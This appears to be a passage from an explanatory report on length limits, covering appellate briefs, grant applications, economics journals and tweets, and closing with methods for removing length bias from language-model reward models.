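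Only two courts had data readily available to show the committee how many briefs a cut would affect. In the Eighth Circuit, about 19% of briefs in cases with oral argument had between 12,500 and 14,000 words, and another 4% were longer. In the D.C. Circuit, the shares were 23% and 4% of all briefs. That band covers only about a tenth of the permitted range, so many lawyers were probably writing close to the limit, although most were not. Even if every D.C. Circuit brief in the band had been at the 14,000-word maximum, a cut to 13,000 would have shortened the average brief by only 230 words. The limit the committee adopted could therefore bring only a small reduction in what judges read, unless lawyers well below it also began to write less.

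The D.C. Circuit had also used a lower limit, 12,500 words, from 1993 to 1998, and the committee's chairman knew of no evidence that it had caused problems. This is mildly reassuring at best, because briefs don't show which arguments lawyers left out.

### Length and winning

If judges punish long briefs, appellants who file them should lose more often. Sisk and Heise tested this on civil appeals that the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, decided from 2010 to 2013. For each year, they randomly selected 50 unpublished decisions, then added randomly selected published ones until the ratio of published to unpublished decisions matched the court's. They excluded criminal, immigration and prisoner cases, and appeals in which either side had no lawyer. They measured length mostly by the word count that lawyers certify at the end of a brief. When a brief had no certificate, they used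 a word processor to count the words in its argument sections. They used the longest brief when several parties on one side filed separately.

They analyzed individual judges' votes, counting a vote as a win for the appellant if the judge wanted to overturn the trial court on any issue, even while upholding it on others. By that standard, appellants won 34.4% of 816 votes. The average lengths, in words, were as follows.

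| Who filed the brief | Winning side | Losing side |
|---|---|---|
| Appellant | 10,355 | 8,776 |
| Appellee | 9,752 | 10,491 |

Winning appellants therefore wrote about 18% more than losing ones. Sisk and Heise ran a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of a vote to reverse. The regression included the length of both briefs, the lawyers' experience, the type of legal issue, the stage at which the trial court ended the case, the kinds of parties, whether the judges heard oral argument and whether they published their decision. Longer appellant briefs still went with more reversals, and a link that strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The length of the appellee's brief made no detectable difference overall. But among published decisions alone, longer appellee briefs went with fewer reversals, which would fit the idea that important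 cases need more explanation from both sides.

The pattern was clearest for very short briefs. Every appellant who filed 3,000 words or fewer lost. Sisk and Heise count 39 such cases, but if these are judges' votes, like their other totals, they come from only about 13 appeals. Success did not keep rising with length, since the reversal rate was nearly 55% for briefs of 10,001 to 11,000 words but around 45% for those of 12,001 to 14,000.

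The regression probably overstates how certain the link is. Three judges usually read the same brief and vote on the same appeal, so 816 votes represent only about 265 appeals. Sisk and Heise adjusted their margins of error for judges sitting in many cases, but that adjustment does not account for several judges voting on the same brief.

A larger difficulty is that length and success may have a common cause. A complicated case may offer more grounds for reversal and also take more words to explain, while a simple, hopeless appeal produces a short brief and would lose even with a longer one. Sisk and Heise stress this themselves and call it "absurd" to suppose that length could directly win an appeal. The legal benchmark described earlier has the same problem, since the models that wrote more also tended to be more capable.

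The regression uses oral argument and publication to control for complexity, but both are poor measures of it. Judges decide whether to hear argument after they have the briefs, so a persuasive brief can help secure a hearing. They decide whether to publish after they know the result. Both factors may partly reflect how strong the appeal looked to the judges, and neither measures how much explanation the case needed when the lawyer wrote the brief.

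Sisk and Heise nevertheless argued that the lower limit proposed in 2014 could hurt appellants most, because appellants have to overcome the courts' general tendency to uphold trial judges. This could be true even if length itself has no effect, provided that the strongest appeals are the ones that need the space. They also suggested that extra words might remain useful up to 14,000 in complex appeals. Their data cannot support this second claim, because it is about the effect of length. The lower success rate of the longest briefs gives some reason to doubt it, although those briefs may simply have come from harder cases.

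Samaha, Heise and Sisk (2020), in *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, extended the inquiry to civil appeals in three federal courts. They found no evidence that short briefs are more persuasive, and they called the evidence for long appellant briefs "provocative". Their results on complexity only partly fit the common-cause explanation. Judges were more likely to vote for reversal when both sides had appealed, but complex trial court proceedings may be associated with votes to uphold the decision. If so, some kinds of complexity lengthen the briefs of appellants who then lose, which would hide part of any benefit from length rather than exaggerate it.

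Length is only one feature of a brief, and a concise lawyer might also write in shorter sentences. Long and Christensen (2011), in *Does the Readability of Your Brief Affect Your Chance of Winning*, examined 882 briefs from state courts, federal courts and the Supreme Court. They scored each with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which gives higher marks to easier text:

$$\text{score} = 206.835 - 84.6\,s - 1.015\,w$$

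where $s$ stands for syllables per word and $w$ for words per sentence, both averaged over the text. They found no statistically significant link between the score and the outcome. One reason may be that the briefs differed little in readability, which leaves a study with little to detect. The formula also ignores verbosity. Splitting every 30-word sentence into two of 15 words raises the score by about 15 points without removing a single word, and a brief that makes the same point four times in short sentences scores well. The result therefore says little about whether cutting padding helps.

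These studies compare how lawyers chose to write with whether they won, so they don't show how a word limit affects the quality of a brief. The appeals Sisk and Heise studied all ended before the 2016 cut, and the lawyers all worked under the same 14,000-word limit. A limit makes a given lawyer write less about a given case, and its effect depends on what the lawyer cuts. The brief improves if the lawyer cuts the third statement of a theme, but is badly weakened if the cut removes the argument that would have persuaded the judges.

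In 2015 a committee member said the committee would monitor the effects of the new limit. Because the courts chose different limits, a researcher could do this by comparing briefs from before and after December 2016 in the Eighth Circuit, which accepted 13,000 words, with briefs from the same years in the Ninth, which kept 14,000. The comparison would show whether briefs became shorter and whether lawyers who were already far below the limit changed their habits too. Winning would be a poor measure of quality because the limit applies to both sides, so better briefs from both need not change who wins. Readers would have to judge the briefs themselves, preferably without knowing which limit applied.

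### Ways round the word count

Counting words ended the tricks with typefaces but created a new loophole, because a word processor treats any unbroken run of characters as one word. In 2015 the inventor Lakshmi Arunachalam and her company Pi-Net International, appealing in a patent case against JPMorgan Chase, filed an opening brief that met the 14,000-word limit only because many of its spaces were missing. One case citation, 14 words long when written properly, appeared as a single word. JPMorgan filed a motion, and the court ordered the appellants to explain why it should not dismiss the appeal.

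They offered a corrected brief that saved words in other ways. It left out words such as "the" and "a", according to ABA Journal's *Squished-together words don't count as one, Federal Circuit says; appeal is tossed*. The Federal Circuit's *Pi-Net International, Inc. v. JPMorgan Chase & Co* (2015) describes how the brief also replaced citations and phrases with codes. Codes such as "TOA1" sent the reader to the table of authorities, a list of cited sources that does not count towards the limit. Others, such as "CR1", stood for something said earlier in the brief. The judges found these so poorly explained that they were nearly incomprehensible, concluded that both versions would exceed the limit if written properly, and dismissed the appeal. Arunachalam denied having broken the limit and pointed to a table that defined the abbreviations.

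This is an example of *displacement*, the shift of effort from a feature that a rule restrains to one it does not. The word count fell, but the reader had to absorb the same amount of argument and decode it as well. Replacing a 14-word citation with a code saves 13 words but makes the reader look up the code elsewhere in the document. Acronyms have the same effect on a smaller scale. A judge can read familiar ones without extra effort, but a brief full of newly invented ones is shorter and slower to read.

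A limit in tokens would be harder to evade by deleting spaces, because a language model's software would still split the merged string into several tokens. Using codes and dropping articles would still save tokens, so changing the unit prevents one way of evading the limit but not others, as it did in 1998.

Another way to stay under a word limit is to refer to an argument in a different document instead of repeating it. In 2024 a lawyer for Comcast, in a dispute with the speech-recognition company Promptu, used a footnote to adopt an argument from a brief in a related case. The footnote brought in nearly 2,000 words, which would have put the brief more than 1,300 words over the limit. ABA Journal's *Court scolds Weil partner for brief found to 'incorporate by reference'* reports that Promptu's lawyers objected and cited an earlier decision against the same law firm for the same practice.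 The lawyer did not withdraw the argument, maintaining that the earlier rulings did not cover a brief by the same party in a companion appeal and that he had meant the footnote to save the court's time. The Federal Circuit disagreed on both points, since judges would have had to read across several briefs in separate cases. It accepted that he had made the mistake in good faith and imposed no penalty, but warned that future offenders would probably face one.

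In both disputes, the opposing party alerted the court. Opposing lawyers have to read a brief closely to answer it, and they gain if the court rejects it. The courts' own checks are weaker. Lawyers certify their own word counts, and clerks may count the words in a filing that looks suspiciously long. Word-counting software would have reproduced the false total for Pi-Net's brief, which ran words together, and would have missed the argument that Comcast's brief borrowed from elsewhere. These are only cases in which someone objected and the court responded, so they do not show how common evasion is.

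Parties can sometimes get more space without breaking any rule. The limit applies to each brief, and when a court handles several appeals together, each appellant may still file a full-length one. Duane Morris puts the total for an ordinary appeal at 32,500 words for two principal briefs and a reply. A second appellant who files separately can add a 13,000-word opening brief and a 6,500-word reply, and each additional appellee may also file a principal brief.

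## Page limits on grant applications and journal articles

Court records show who won an appeal, but not whether a longer or shorter brief would have helped the judges more. Research funders and journals also set hard limits on length, and several changed their limits abruptly, which let researchers compare submissions from before and after.

### The shorter NIH application

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, used to allow 25 pages for the research plan in an R01, its main grant. For applications due on or after 25 January 2010, it cut the limit to 12 pages, plus one page for the project's aims.

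According to NIH's *Shortened/Restructured Applications*, the change was meant to reduce the administrative burden on applicants, reviewers and staff. In NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency put more weight on focusing everyone's attention on the essential science, and it also hoped to avoid overloading reviewers and to let more of them read each application. *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* recounts that in February 2008 an advisory group had recommended both shorter applications and more reviewers for each one, ideally four or more. Shorter applications would offset the added reading, because four reviewers reading 12 pages each read 48 pages in total, about as many as two reviewers reading 25 each.

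The decision rested largely on opinion. NIH received more than 5,000 responses to a public consultation that closed in January 2007, and respondents favoured a shorter application by about three to one. Of the respondents, 68% thought 15 pages would convey scientific ideas as well as 25, and another 19% thought a shorter application would convey them better. Half expected a shorter application to take less time to prepare, and 27% expected it to take the same time. They were predicting the effects of a form they had not yet used, and NIH then set the limit below the 15 pages they had considered.

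NIH also explored running about seven pilots, with limits of 7, 10 or 15 pages and a questionnaire for reviewers and staff. But in its later account of the decision, NIH cited only the consultation and its working groups' views, not any pilot results.

NIH surveyed applicants and reviewers after it cut the page limit from 25 to 12, but no chapter of its *Enhancing Peer Review Survey Results Report* is devoted to page length. The chapters cover a new nine-point scoring scale, separate scores for each review criterion, templates for reviewers' comments, and the overall satisfaction of applicants and reviewers. Overall satisfaction is a poor guide to the effect of the limit, because NIH changed the scoring, the review criteria and the rules on resubmission at about the same time. In *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues (2022)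 reviewed 50 reforms by funders around the world. They count shorter applications among the reforms that helped, but the outcome their table lists for NIH's cut is a shorter application.

A tight limit may favour applicants who write well over those with better ideas. Akst, in *New NIH grant applications*, quotes the view that applicants now had to "jam things into a shorter space", and explains how to cut sentences without losing substance. NIH gave more basic advice, telling applicants to read the instructions carefully and address the review criteria. But a long form favours applicants who have the time to fill it.

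Applicants could also get around the new limit by putting extra details of the research in sections that had no page limit, such as the one on protecting human subjects. NIH told applicants not to do this. It told reviewers that they did not have to consider such text, and advised them to note it in their critiques so that it would appear in the official summary of the review. Software checked the length of each section separately, applicants could not continue one section in the space for another, and the font had to be at least 11 points.

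Asking reviewers to watch for misplaced text makes sense, because software can count pages but can't easily tell whether a paragraph belongs in the human subjects section. Courts similarly rely on opposing lawyers. But the penalty was mild, since a reviewer had to read the extra text to recognise it and might still have found it persuasive.

NIH has since raised the limit on the biographical sketch, from four pages to five in 2015, so that researchers could describe up to five of their most significant contributions, according to its *Report on the Results of the Enhancing Peer Review Surveys*. *Optimizing NIH 2025* proposes halving the R01's research section again, to six pages. It specifies that detailed methods and preliminary results should be removed, whereas the 2010 page limit let applicants choose what to cut.

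### A shorter form that took longer to prepare

Experience in Australia suggests that shortening a grant application may increase the time it takes, which most people who answered NIH's consultation did not expect. In 2014 the National Health and Medical Research Council cut the online application form for its Project Grants, the country's largest source of funding for new medical research, from 180 fields to 68. Applications shrank from about 100 pages to 50.

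Barnett, Graves and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of a streamlined funding application process on application time*, surveyed applicants in 2012 and 2014. The average time spent on an application, counting everyone who worked on it, rose from 34 working days to 38. For a funding round with 3,727 applications, this is an increase from 547 working years to 614.

The increase came mostly from researchers other than the leader of the project, as the average days per person show.

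| Type of application | Role | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Lead researcher | 27.2 | 28.7 |
| New | Other researchers | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Resubmitted | Lead researcher | 21.0 | 17.7 |
| Resubmitted | Other researchers | 4.0 | 6.5 |

Neither change for lead researchers was large enough to rule out chance. The extra two or three days for each of the other researchers add up, because an application can have as many as ten researchers. Barnett and colleagues suggest that the other researchers had to rewrite their two-page track records to suit the new format. If so, part of the extra time was needed only once, and later rounds would have taken less.

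They also offer two explanations that would continue to hold over time. One is that researchers decide how much time to spend based on what they could gain. The average grant was worth 650,000 Australian dollars and about a fifth of applications succeeded, so the expected return was about 130,000 dollars, which could justify a month or two of work however long the form was. The other is competition. The success rate had fallen from 23.5% in 2010 to 16.9% in 2013, and when total funding is fixed, an applicant has to do better than the others, not just reach a certain standard.

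A shorter form can help even if the total time stays the same. Applicants spent half as long logged in to the submission system, and some said they had put the time into the science instead. Their effort was displaced rather than saved, but it went where the funder wanted it. Three-quarters of the researchers surveyed preferred the new process. The council had left the scientific plan and the track records mostly unchanged, and those sections took most of the time. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a funder halves the scientific argument itself, as NIH did.

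The survey relied on people's memories of how long they had worked, and its samples of 446 researchers in 2012 and 236 in 2014 were not random. Researchers from Australia's eight leading universities were under-represented. No comparison group kept the old form, so Barnett and colleagues could not separate the effect of the shorter form from that of growing competition. The safest conclusion is that halving the pages did not visibly save time.

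A much tighter limit may work differently. Barnett, Herbert and colleagues (2015), in *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*, studied a Queensland scheme that asked for fewer than 1,200 words. Applicants took about seven days on average, according to Recio-Saucedo and colleagues. But *Peer review of health research funding proposals* cautions that the scheme was new, required researchers to work with healthcare professionals, and interviewed shortlisted applicants. The interviews could make up for what the short proposals left out. And when the US National Science Foundation tried two-page synopses, its reviewers asked for four pages.

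Applicants in Britain mostly want funders to remove administrative information from applications. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* reports that the most common suggestion in a large survey was to ask for less information and simplify the forms. Some funders ask for a short outline first and request a full application only from those who pass. In *An in-depth exploration of researcher experiences of time and effort*, researchers said this often doesn't save work, because they have to plan much of the project and get approvals before writing the outline. The outline therefore takes more work than its page count suggests.

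### A 40-page limit at two economics journals

Articles in the five leading economics journals grew from an average of 16 pages in the early 1970s to 45 pages in 2011–12. Conversable Economist's *why longer economics articles* (2014), a blog post by the managing editor of another economics journal, suggests that they grew because referees ask for more tests, authors have more data to describe, and cheap computing makes it easy to run many analyses. Some of the growth may also be bloat, but a page limit applies whatever the cause.

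In September 2008 the *American Economic Review* (AER), one of the top five economics journals, limited new submissions to 40 pages with 1.5 line spacing, or 50 with double spacing. The limit covered references, tables and figures, but not appendices marked "Not for Publication". In the previous year, 40% of submissions would have exceeded the limit. The *Journal of the European Economic Association* (JEEA), a respected but newer journal, adopted the same rule in March 2009.

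Card and DellaVigna (2012), in *Revealed Preferences for Journals*, used the two policies to study how authors respond to a limit. In their model, the author of a paper of $\ell$ pages submits it to the journal if

$$s \ge c(\ell),$$

where $s$ is how much more the author expects to gain from that journal than from the next best one, and $c(\ell)$ is the cost of cutting the paper to the limit. The cost is zero for a paper that already fits and rises with every page over. Authors who have much to gain will therefore cut, while those with a good alternative will send the paper elsewhere.

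The number of papers just under 40 pages is an unreliable measure of the two responses, because authors could also reach 40 pages by changing the spacing, margins or font. At the AER, the share of submissions with 39 or 40 pages rose from 6% to 21%. To account for formatting, Card and DellaVigna had assistants measure it in every manuscript, and converted each one to standard pages of 2,550 characters. After the conversion, the peak at 40 pages disappeared.

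They then compared papers of up to 30 standard pages, which the limit should not have affected, with longer ones. If the limit drove papers away, submissions of longer papers should have fallen relative to those of shorter ones. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affects both groups equally. Weekly submissions were as follows.

| Journal | Papers | Without the limit | With the limit |
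|---|---|---|---|
| AER | 30 pages or fewer | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| AER | More than 30 pages | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| JEEA | 30 pages or fewer | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| JEEA | More than 30 pages | 5.7 | 3.7 |

At the AER, papers over 30 pages gained 1.5 submissions a week relative to shorter ones, which could easily be due to chance. The data rule out a loss of more than about 0.6 a week. With the dividing line at 35 pages, the estimate becomes a loss of 1.35 a week, which could also be due to chance. Card and DellaVigna prefer the 30-page line because reformatting can change how many papers fall between 30 and 35 pages. They conclude that the AER lost few or no long papers, and that a typical author would have cut more than 20 pages to stay eligible.

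JEEA lost about 2.15 longer papers a week, or 38% of them. That is roughly the number that had exceeded the limit before, and papers did not cluster near 40 pages, so it appears that almost everyone with an overlong paper submitted elsewhere. The journal stopped enforcing the rule after 15 weeks, and submissions soon recovered. The estimate is imprecise because JEEA received only 95 papers in that time, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 49% of all submissions. The loss might also have shrunk if the rule had lasted, because an author rejected by another journal would have had one fewer alternative and might then have agreed to shorten the paper for JEEA.

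Card and DellaVigna attribute the contrast to the competition each journal faced. Most economists value publication in the AER so highly that they will readily shorten a paper for it, while an author considering JEEA could choose among several journals of similar standing. A model in training cannot submit its answer elsewhere, so in this respect it is closer to an author who must publish in the AER.

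Losing long papers may also have lowered the quality of JEEA's submissions. Among papers submitted before or after the period when the limit applied, those with more than 50 standard pages averaged 12.6 citations, against 7.3 for shorter ones. In the year before the AER introduced its limit, its editors requested a revise-and-resubmit for 20% of papers over 50 pages, but only 6.9% of the rest. As with court briefs, the longer papers may have done better only because their authors had more to report, but a journal that turns them away still loses good papers.

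### Cutting, reformatting and moving

Authors kept submitting to the AER after it introduced its page limit, but the limit did little to shorten their papers. The average submission fell from 37.8 pages to 33.9. With the amount of text per page standardized, it fell only from 35.5 pages to 33.9, a little under 5%. Reformatting therefore accounts for about 2.3 of the 3.9 pages, or 2.0 of 4.2 after Card and DellaVigna adjust for differences between fields and editors.

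Some of this reformatting was legitimate, since the new rules let authors switch from double spacing to 1.5. Authors also broke the rules. Between 20% and 30% of submissions used line spacing of 1.2 or 1.3, about 10% used an 11-point font instead of the required 12, and 13% reduced the left and right margins to a combined 1.8 inches or less. The staff sent back manuscripts that were far too long but did not try to police small formatting violations. US appeals courts had dealt with similar tricks a decade earlier by counting words.

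The remaining decrease did not come from tighter prose either.

| Part of the submission | Average pages in the year before | Average pages in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Main text and references, at standard density | 25.6 | 26.1 |
| Tables and figures | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Appendices for publication | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Online appendices, exempt from the limit | 0.6 | 3.0 |

The main text stayed the same length, within the margin of error. Authors cut about one and a half pages from the printed appendices and added more than two to the online ones. Including online appendices, the average submission went from about 36 pages to about 37, so the limit moved material without reducing the total.

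Moving material out of the main text can still help readers. Conversable Economist points out that an article serves both to document the research in full and to tell other people what it found. An online appendix keeps the documentation available without making everyone read it. This helps casual readers, who can safely skip the appendix, but a referee who has to check a proof or a data source may have as much to read as before. Judges had the same problem when a lawyer adopted an argument from another brief, because they could not decide the case without reading that argument.

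The average length of accepted papers hardly changed after the limit. In a sample of 429, it fell from 40.2 standard pages to 39.9, or by 0.7 pages after adjustment, and either difference could be due to chance. Papers had been losing about 2.2 pages between submission and acceptance, but they lost none once the limit was in place. Authors who had already made cuts to meet the limit apparently made fewer cuts later, or added text that referees requested. The limit applied to submissions, and Card and DellaVigna suggest that a limit on the final version might have shortened the journal more.

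Economists don't seem to have changed how they write, either. Card and DellaVigna checked about 270 working papers a year from 2007 to 2012, all from the National Bureau of Economic Research, where many economists post their drafts. The average length stayed at around 45 pages, and papers of 39 to 41 pages didn't become more common. Authors shortened their papers only when a journal required it.

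Limits seem to work better at journals that specialize in short articles. Conversable Economist quotes Card and DellaVigna on *Psychological Science*, which was founded in 1988, accepts research papers of no more than 4,000 words, and quickly became a leading journal in its field. Authors with longer papers can send them to other journals. The blogger edits the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which keeps to about 1,000 pages a year and whose articles have grown little since 1987. Because that budget is pooled, he can give more room to an article that needs it. But he also spends most of his working time editing the articles, so the page budget may not be the only reason they have stayed short. Even there, online appendices are becoming more common.

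### What shortening does to the text

These studies counted pages, papers, citations and days of work, but did not measure whether readers thought the shortened text was better. The nearest causal evidence comes from much shorter texts, posts on Twitter (now X). On 7 November 2017, Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters in most languages without warning.

Gligorić, Anderson and West (2018), in *How Constraints Affect Content*, compared tweets of 136 to 140 characters from just before and just after Twitter raised its character limit. Before the change, writers had shortened many of these tweets to fit. Afterwards, a tweet of the same length was far below the limit, so the writer had little reason to shorten it. To control for differences between users, the researchers matched tweets by the same user. In a separate analysis, they controlled for topic by matching tweets with the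 same hashtags.

People writing under the tighter limit used more abbreviations and contractions, wrote "&" instead of "and" more often, and left out "the" more often. They did not drop the spaces after punctuation, which suggests they were unwilling to write incorrectly to save characters. Sentences had about the same number of words under both limits. Tweets of 91 to 100 characters, which neither limit affected, showed almost none of these differences, so a general drift in style probably doesn't explain the changes.

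The evidence on quality was weaker. When the researchers matched tweets by user, 21.6% of those written under the tighter limit received at least one retweet, against 20.4% of the later ones. When they matched by topic, the later tweets did slightly better, at 29.9% against 28.8%. The share of tweets marked as favourites barely differed in either comparison. The result for matched users also has another possible explanation. Tweets that had to be shortened to fit the limit may have had more content than those that naturally ended at 138 characters, and may have attracted more retweets for that reason.

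An experiment in *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media* (Gligorić, Anderson and West, 2019) came closer to isolating the effect of length. The researchers took 60 tweets of exactly 250 characters, which were unlikely to have been shortened to fit the 280-character limit. They paid online workers to shorten each tweet to eight lengths, from about 213 characters to about 38, while keeping all the important information. Other workers then had to answer three questions about the content from the shortened version alone. If they failed, someone else shortened the tweet again. The researchers waived this check only for the shortest versions, which were too short to preserve the meaning.

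Another group compared each new version with the original and predicted which would get more retweets. Each comparison received 50 votes, for a total of 27,000. Any editing might improve a tweet, such as by fixing typos, so the researchers also included versions that were only one to five characters shorter. Most voters picked these lightly edited versions over the originals for 65% of the tweets. Versions with larger cuts did better still, on average, until the cuts reached 30–40% of the original length. Cuts of 10–20% produced the best results.

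Moderate shortening therefore improved these texts, as judged by people guessing what others would share. People who preferred a short version mentioned concision, directness and clarity, while those who preferred the original valued its information and completeness. The workers who shortened the texts mostly kept verbs and negations and dropped articles and adverbs. They typically took 48 seconds and were not professional writers, which slightly eases the worry that limits reward writing skill. But trimming a tweet is far easier than deciding which parts of a 25-page research plan a reviewer can do without.

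The experiment favored limits in two ways that ordinary practice does not. The researchers rejected versions that lost essential content, while a court or journal that enforces a limit usually cannot know what the writer left out. The person doing the cutting was also not the author, and may have found it easier to give up words. In a smaller test, Gligorić and colleagues asked other workers to make some of the tweets more likely to be shared, with no target length. Most of them shortened the tweets anyway, by a median of 16%, which was close to the best cut in the main experiment.

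Gligorić, Częstochowska and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change*, re-examined Twitter's new limit using data up to October 2019. Twitter's engineers had chosen 280 by fitting a smooth curve to the lengths of existing tweets. The curve implied that 9% of tweets in English would naturally exceed 140 characters and that 99% would fit within 274. The researchers used the same kind of curve to estimate how many tweets were close to the limit because their writers had shortened them to fit.

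| Device | Squeezed to fit 140, before the change | Longer than 140, after the change | Squeezed to fit 280, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 18.4% | 24.8% | 6.9% |
| Mobile | 9.1% | 10.9% | 2.6% |

Most people did not use the extra room. The most common length stayed between 25 and 30 characters, and on mobile devices, which produced 89% of the tweets, about nine in ten still fitted the old limit. Judges claimed that lawyers, by contrast, fill whatever space they have. Lawyers may fear leaving out the argument that would have won, but Twitter users had little to gain from writing more. Raising a limit therefore need not cause padding if nothing else rewards it.

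Among people using a web browser, though, the share of long tweets closely matched Twitter's forecast only in the first weeks, then rose for about six months as users got used to the extra space. Users also squeezed tweets to fit the new limit, and conjunctions and filler words again became less common near the maximum. The extra room may also have had benefits that retweets do not measure. Gligorić and colleagues cite a study of political tweets that found discussion became more polite and constructive after the limit doubled.

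The old limit had partly determined the lengths the engineers studied, so they could not tell from those lengths how much people would write once the limit changed. They had assumed that people would go on writing as before. Developers could make the same mistake with a language model if they set its token budget from answers that an earlier budget had already shortened.

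## Learned corrections to the reward for length

Length limits on briefs, grant applications and articles count every word equally, so a writer can meet them by cutting a useful argument as easily as a repetition. A learned correction is meant to be more selective, but it requires an estimate of how much of a score comes from length. Developers can make that estimate from scores the reward model has already given, from its internal workings, or during its training. They can also correct for length in the judge that compares finished models.

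### Subtracting a fitted curve

The simplest correction leaves the reward model as it is. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* takes a batch of answers that a reward model has already scored, plots the scores against length in characters, and fits a smooth curve $\hat R(n)$, which gives the typical score at each length. The corrected lead of answer $y_1$ over answer $y_2$ is

$$\hat\Delta = R(y_1) - R(y_2) - \left[\hat R(n_1) - \hat R(n_2)\right].$$

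The curve comes from locally weighted regression. At each length, the method fits a straight line to the nearby points, giving the most weight to the nearest ones. It then repeats the fit with less weight on points far from the curve, so that a few odd scores don't distort it. Correcting 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

Suppose answer A has 1,200 characters and a score of 3.1, and answer B has 600 characters and a score of 2.6. A leads by 0.5, which gives it a 62% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the typical scores at those lengths are 2.9 and 2.0, an average answer of A's length would lead one of B's length by 0.9. Subtracting that difference puts A 0.4 behind and lowers its chance to 40%. A falls behind because it scores only 0.2 above what is typical for its length, while B scores 0.6 above.

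The paper compares its method with a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character. That penalty would lower A's score by 0.6 relative to B's, leaving A 0.1 behind, so both corrections favour B. But reward models use different scales. If all the scores were ten times larger, A would lead by 5, and the same penalty would leave it 4.4 ahead. The fitted curve would scale with the scores, leaving A 4 behind. A developer could choose a new penalty for each reward model, but would need some way of finding the right rate.

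Across 33 reward models, the regression reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. The fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.21, partly because it made some models favour short answers. The paper's main result is a gain of 3.1 points on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. That gain came from applying the fixed penalty and then the regression, so it doesn't measure the effect of the regression alone.

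Choosing the training pairs for DPO with the corrected scores also helped. On a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that adjusts for length, a Llama 3 model's win rate rose from 41.0% with the original scores to 50.5%, and a Gemma 2 model's rose from 62.8% to 69.5%. The fixed penalty, a crude deduction per character, achieved most of this improvement, with win rates of 48.4% and 67.5%.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

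Two years later, Fein and colleagues corrected the reward model from the inside. Before a reward model gives a score, it converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its hidden state $h$, and its last layer turns that list into the score. The researchers averaged the hidden states separately for the concise and the padded correct answers to school mathematics problems. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to length one, is a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from every hidden state, an operation they call nulling:

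$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{padded}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{padded}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}} \rVert}, \qquad h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^{\top} h)\, p.$$

The product $p^{\top}h$ measures how far the hidden state extends along the direction $p$. In most reward models the last layer is a weighted sum of the hidden state, so nulling subtracts that distance times the layer's weight along $p$ from the score. If the distance is 2, a long answer loses 0.6 points when the weight is 0.3, and gains 0.6 when the weight is −0.3 because the model penalises length. The method can therefore correct a bias for or against length without anyone specifying which one the model has.

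The table gives the percentage of cases in which each reward model ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, before and after nulling.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
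| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

Nulling raised the success rate on padded answers by more than ten points for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen model, one of the newer models that penalised length too heavily. The gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to rule out chance. DeBERTa, the oldest model, still favoured length, and its success rate fell by 37 points. That fall is a sign that the correction worked, because DeBERTa could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones without length as a cue.

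Fein and colleagues then applied the direction they had found in school mathematics to RewardBench2, a broader test that includes safety and chat. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The correction would count as a failure for AllenAI-Llama-8B if judged by how close it brings this correlation to zero, even though it had made that model much better at recognising padded correct answers.

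### Separating length from quality during training

An older approach builds the separation into the reward model from the start. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, $R_Q$ for quality and $R_L$ for length. They trained the sum of the two to predict raters' picks, while also minimising

$$\left|\rho(R_Q, n)\right| - \rho(R_L, n),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch of training answers. This pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. A further term keeps the weights behind the two outputs at right angles, so that they draw on different features of the answer. RLHF then uses $R_Q$ and discards $R_L$.

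On a test set of human preferences, the quality score had almost no correlation with length (−0.03), and its accuracy was 69.2%, against 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. It was less accurate than the ordinary model when raters had preferred the longer answer (82.4% against 86.8%) and more accurate when they had preferred the shorter one (45.4% against 39.3%), though 45.4% is still worse than guessing. A score can be uncorrelated with length across a mixed batch but still usually favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

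Correlation also detects only straight-line trends, so a reward that rises up to a medium length and then falls can have zero correlation with length. Zhao and colleagues report that ODIN mostly shifted preferences towards medium-length answers and did less to favour short ones. Their own method trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small second network to learn how the model's scores vary with length, and uses that relation to correct the model. The fitted curve was nearly straight for answers under 100 tokens and then changed shape, so a fixed penalty per token that cancelled the bias in short answers would be wrong for long ones.

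Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replaced correlation with mutual information, written $I$. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only when the two are independent, so it captures curved relations too. If $z$ is the reward model's pick between two answers and $b$ records which answer is longer, their goal is

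$$\max\; I(z;\, x, y_1, y_2) \;-\; \mu\, I(z;\, b),$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the correction. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large model, so the method approximates them. A small classifier tries to guess from the difference between the two hidden states which answer is longer. The reward model learns to predict raters' picks while making the classifier's guesses less reliable, and the two take turns training.

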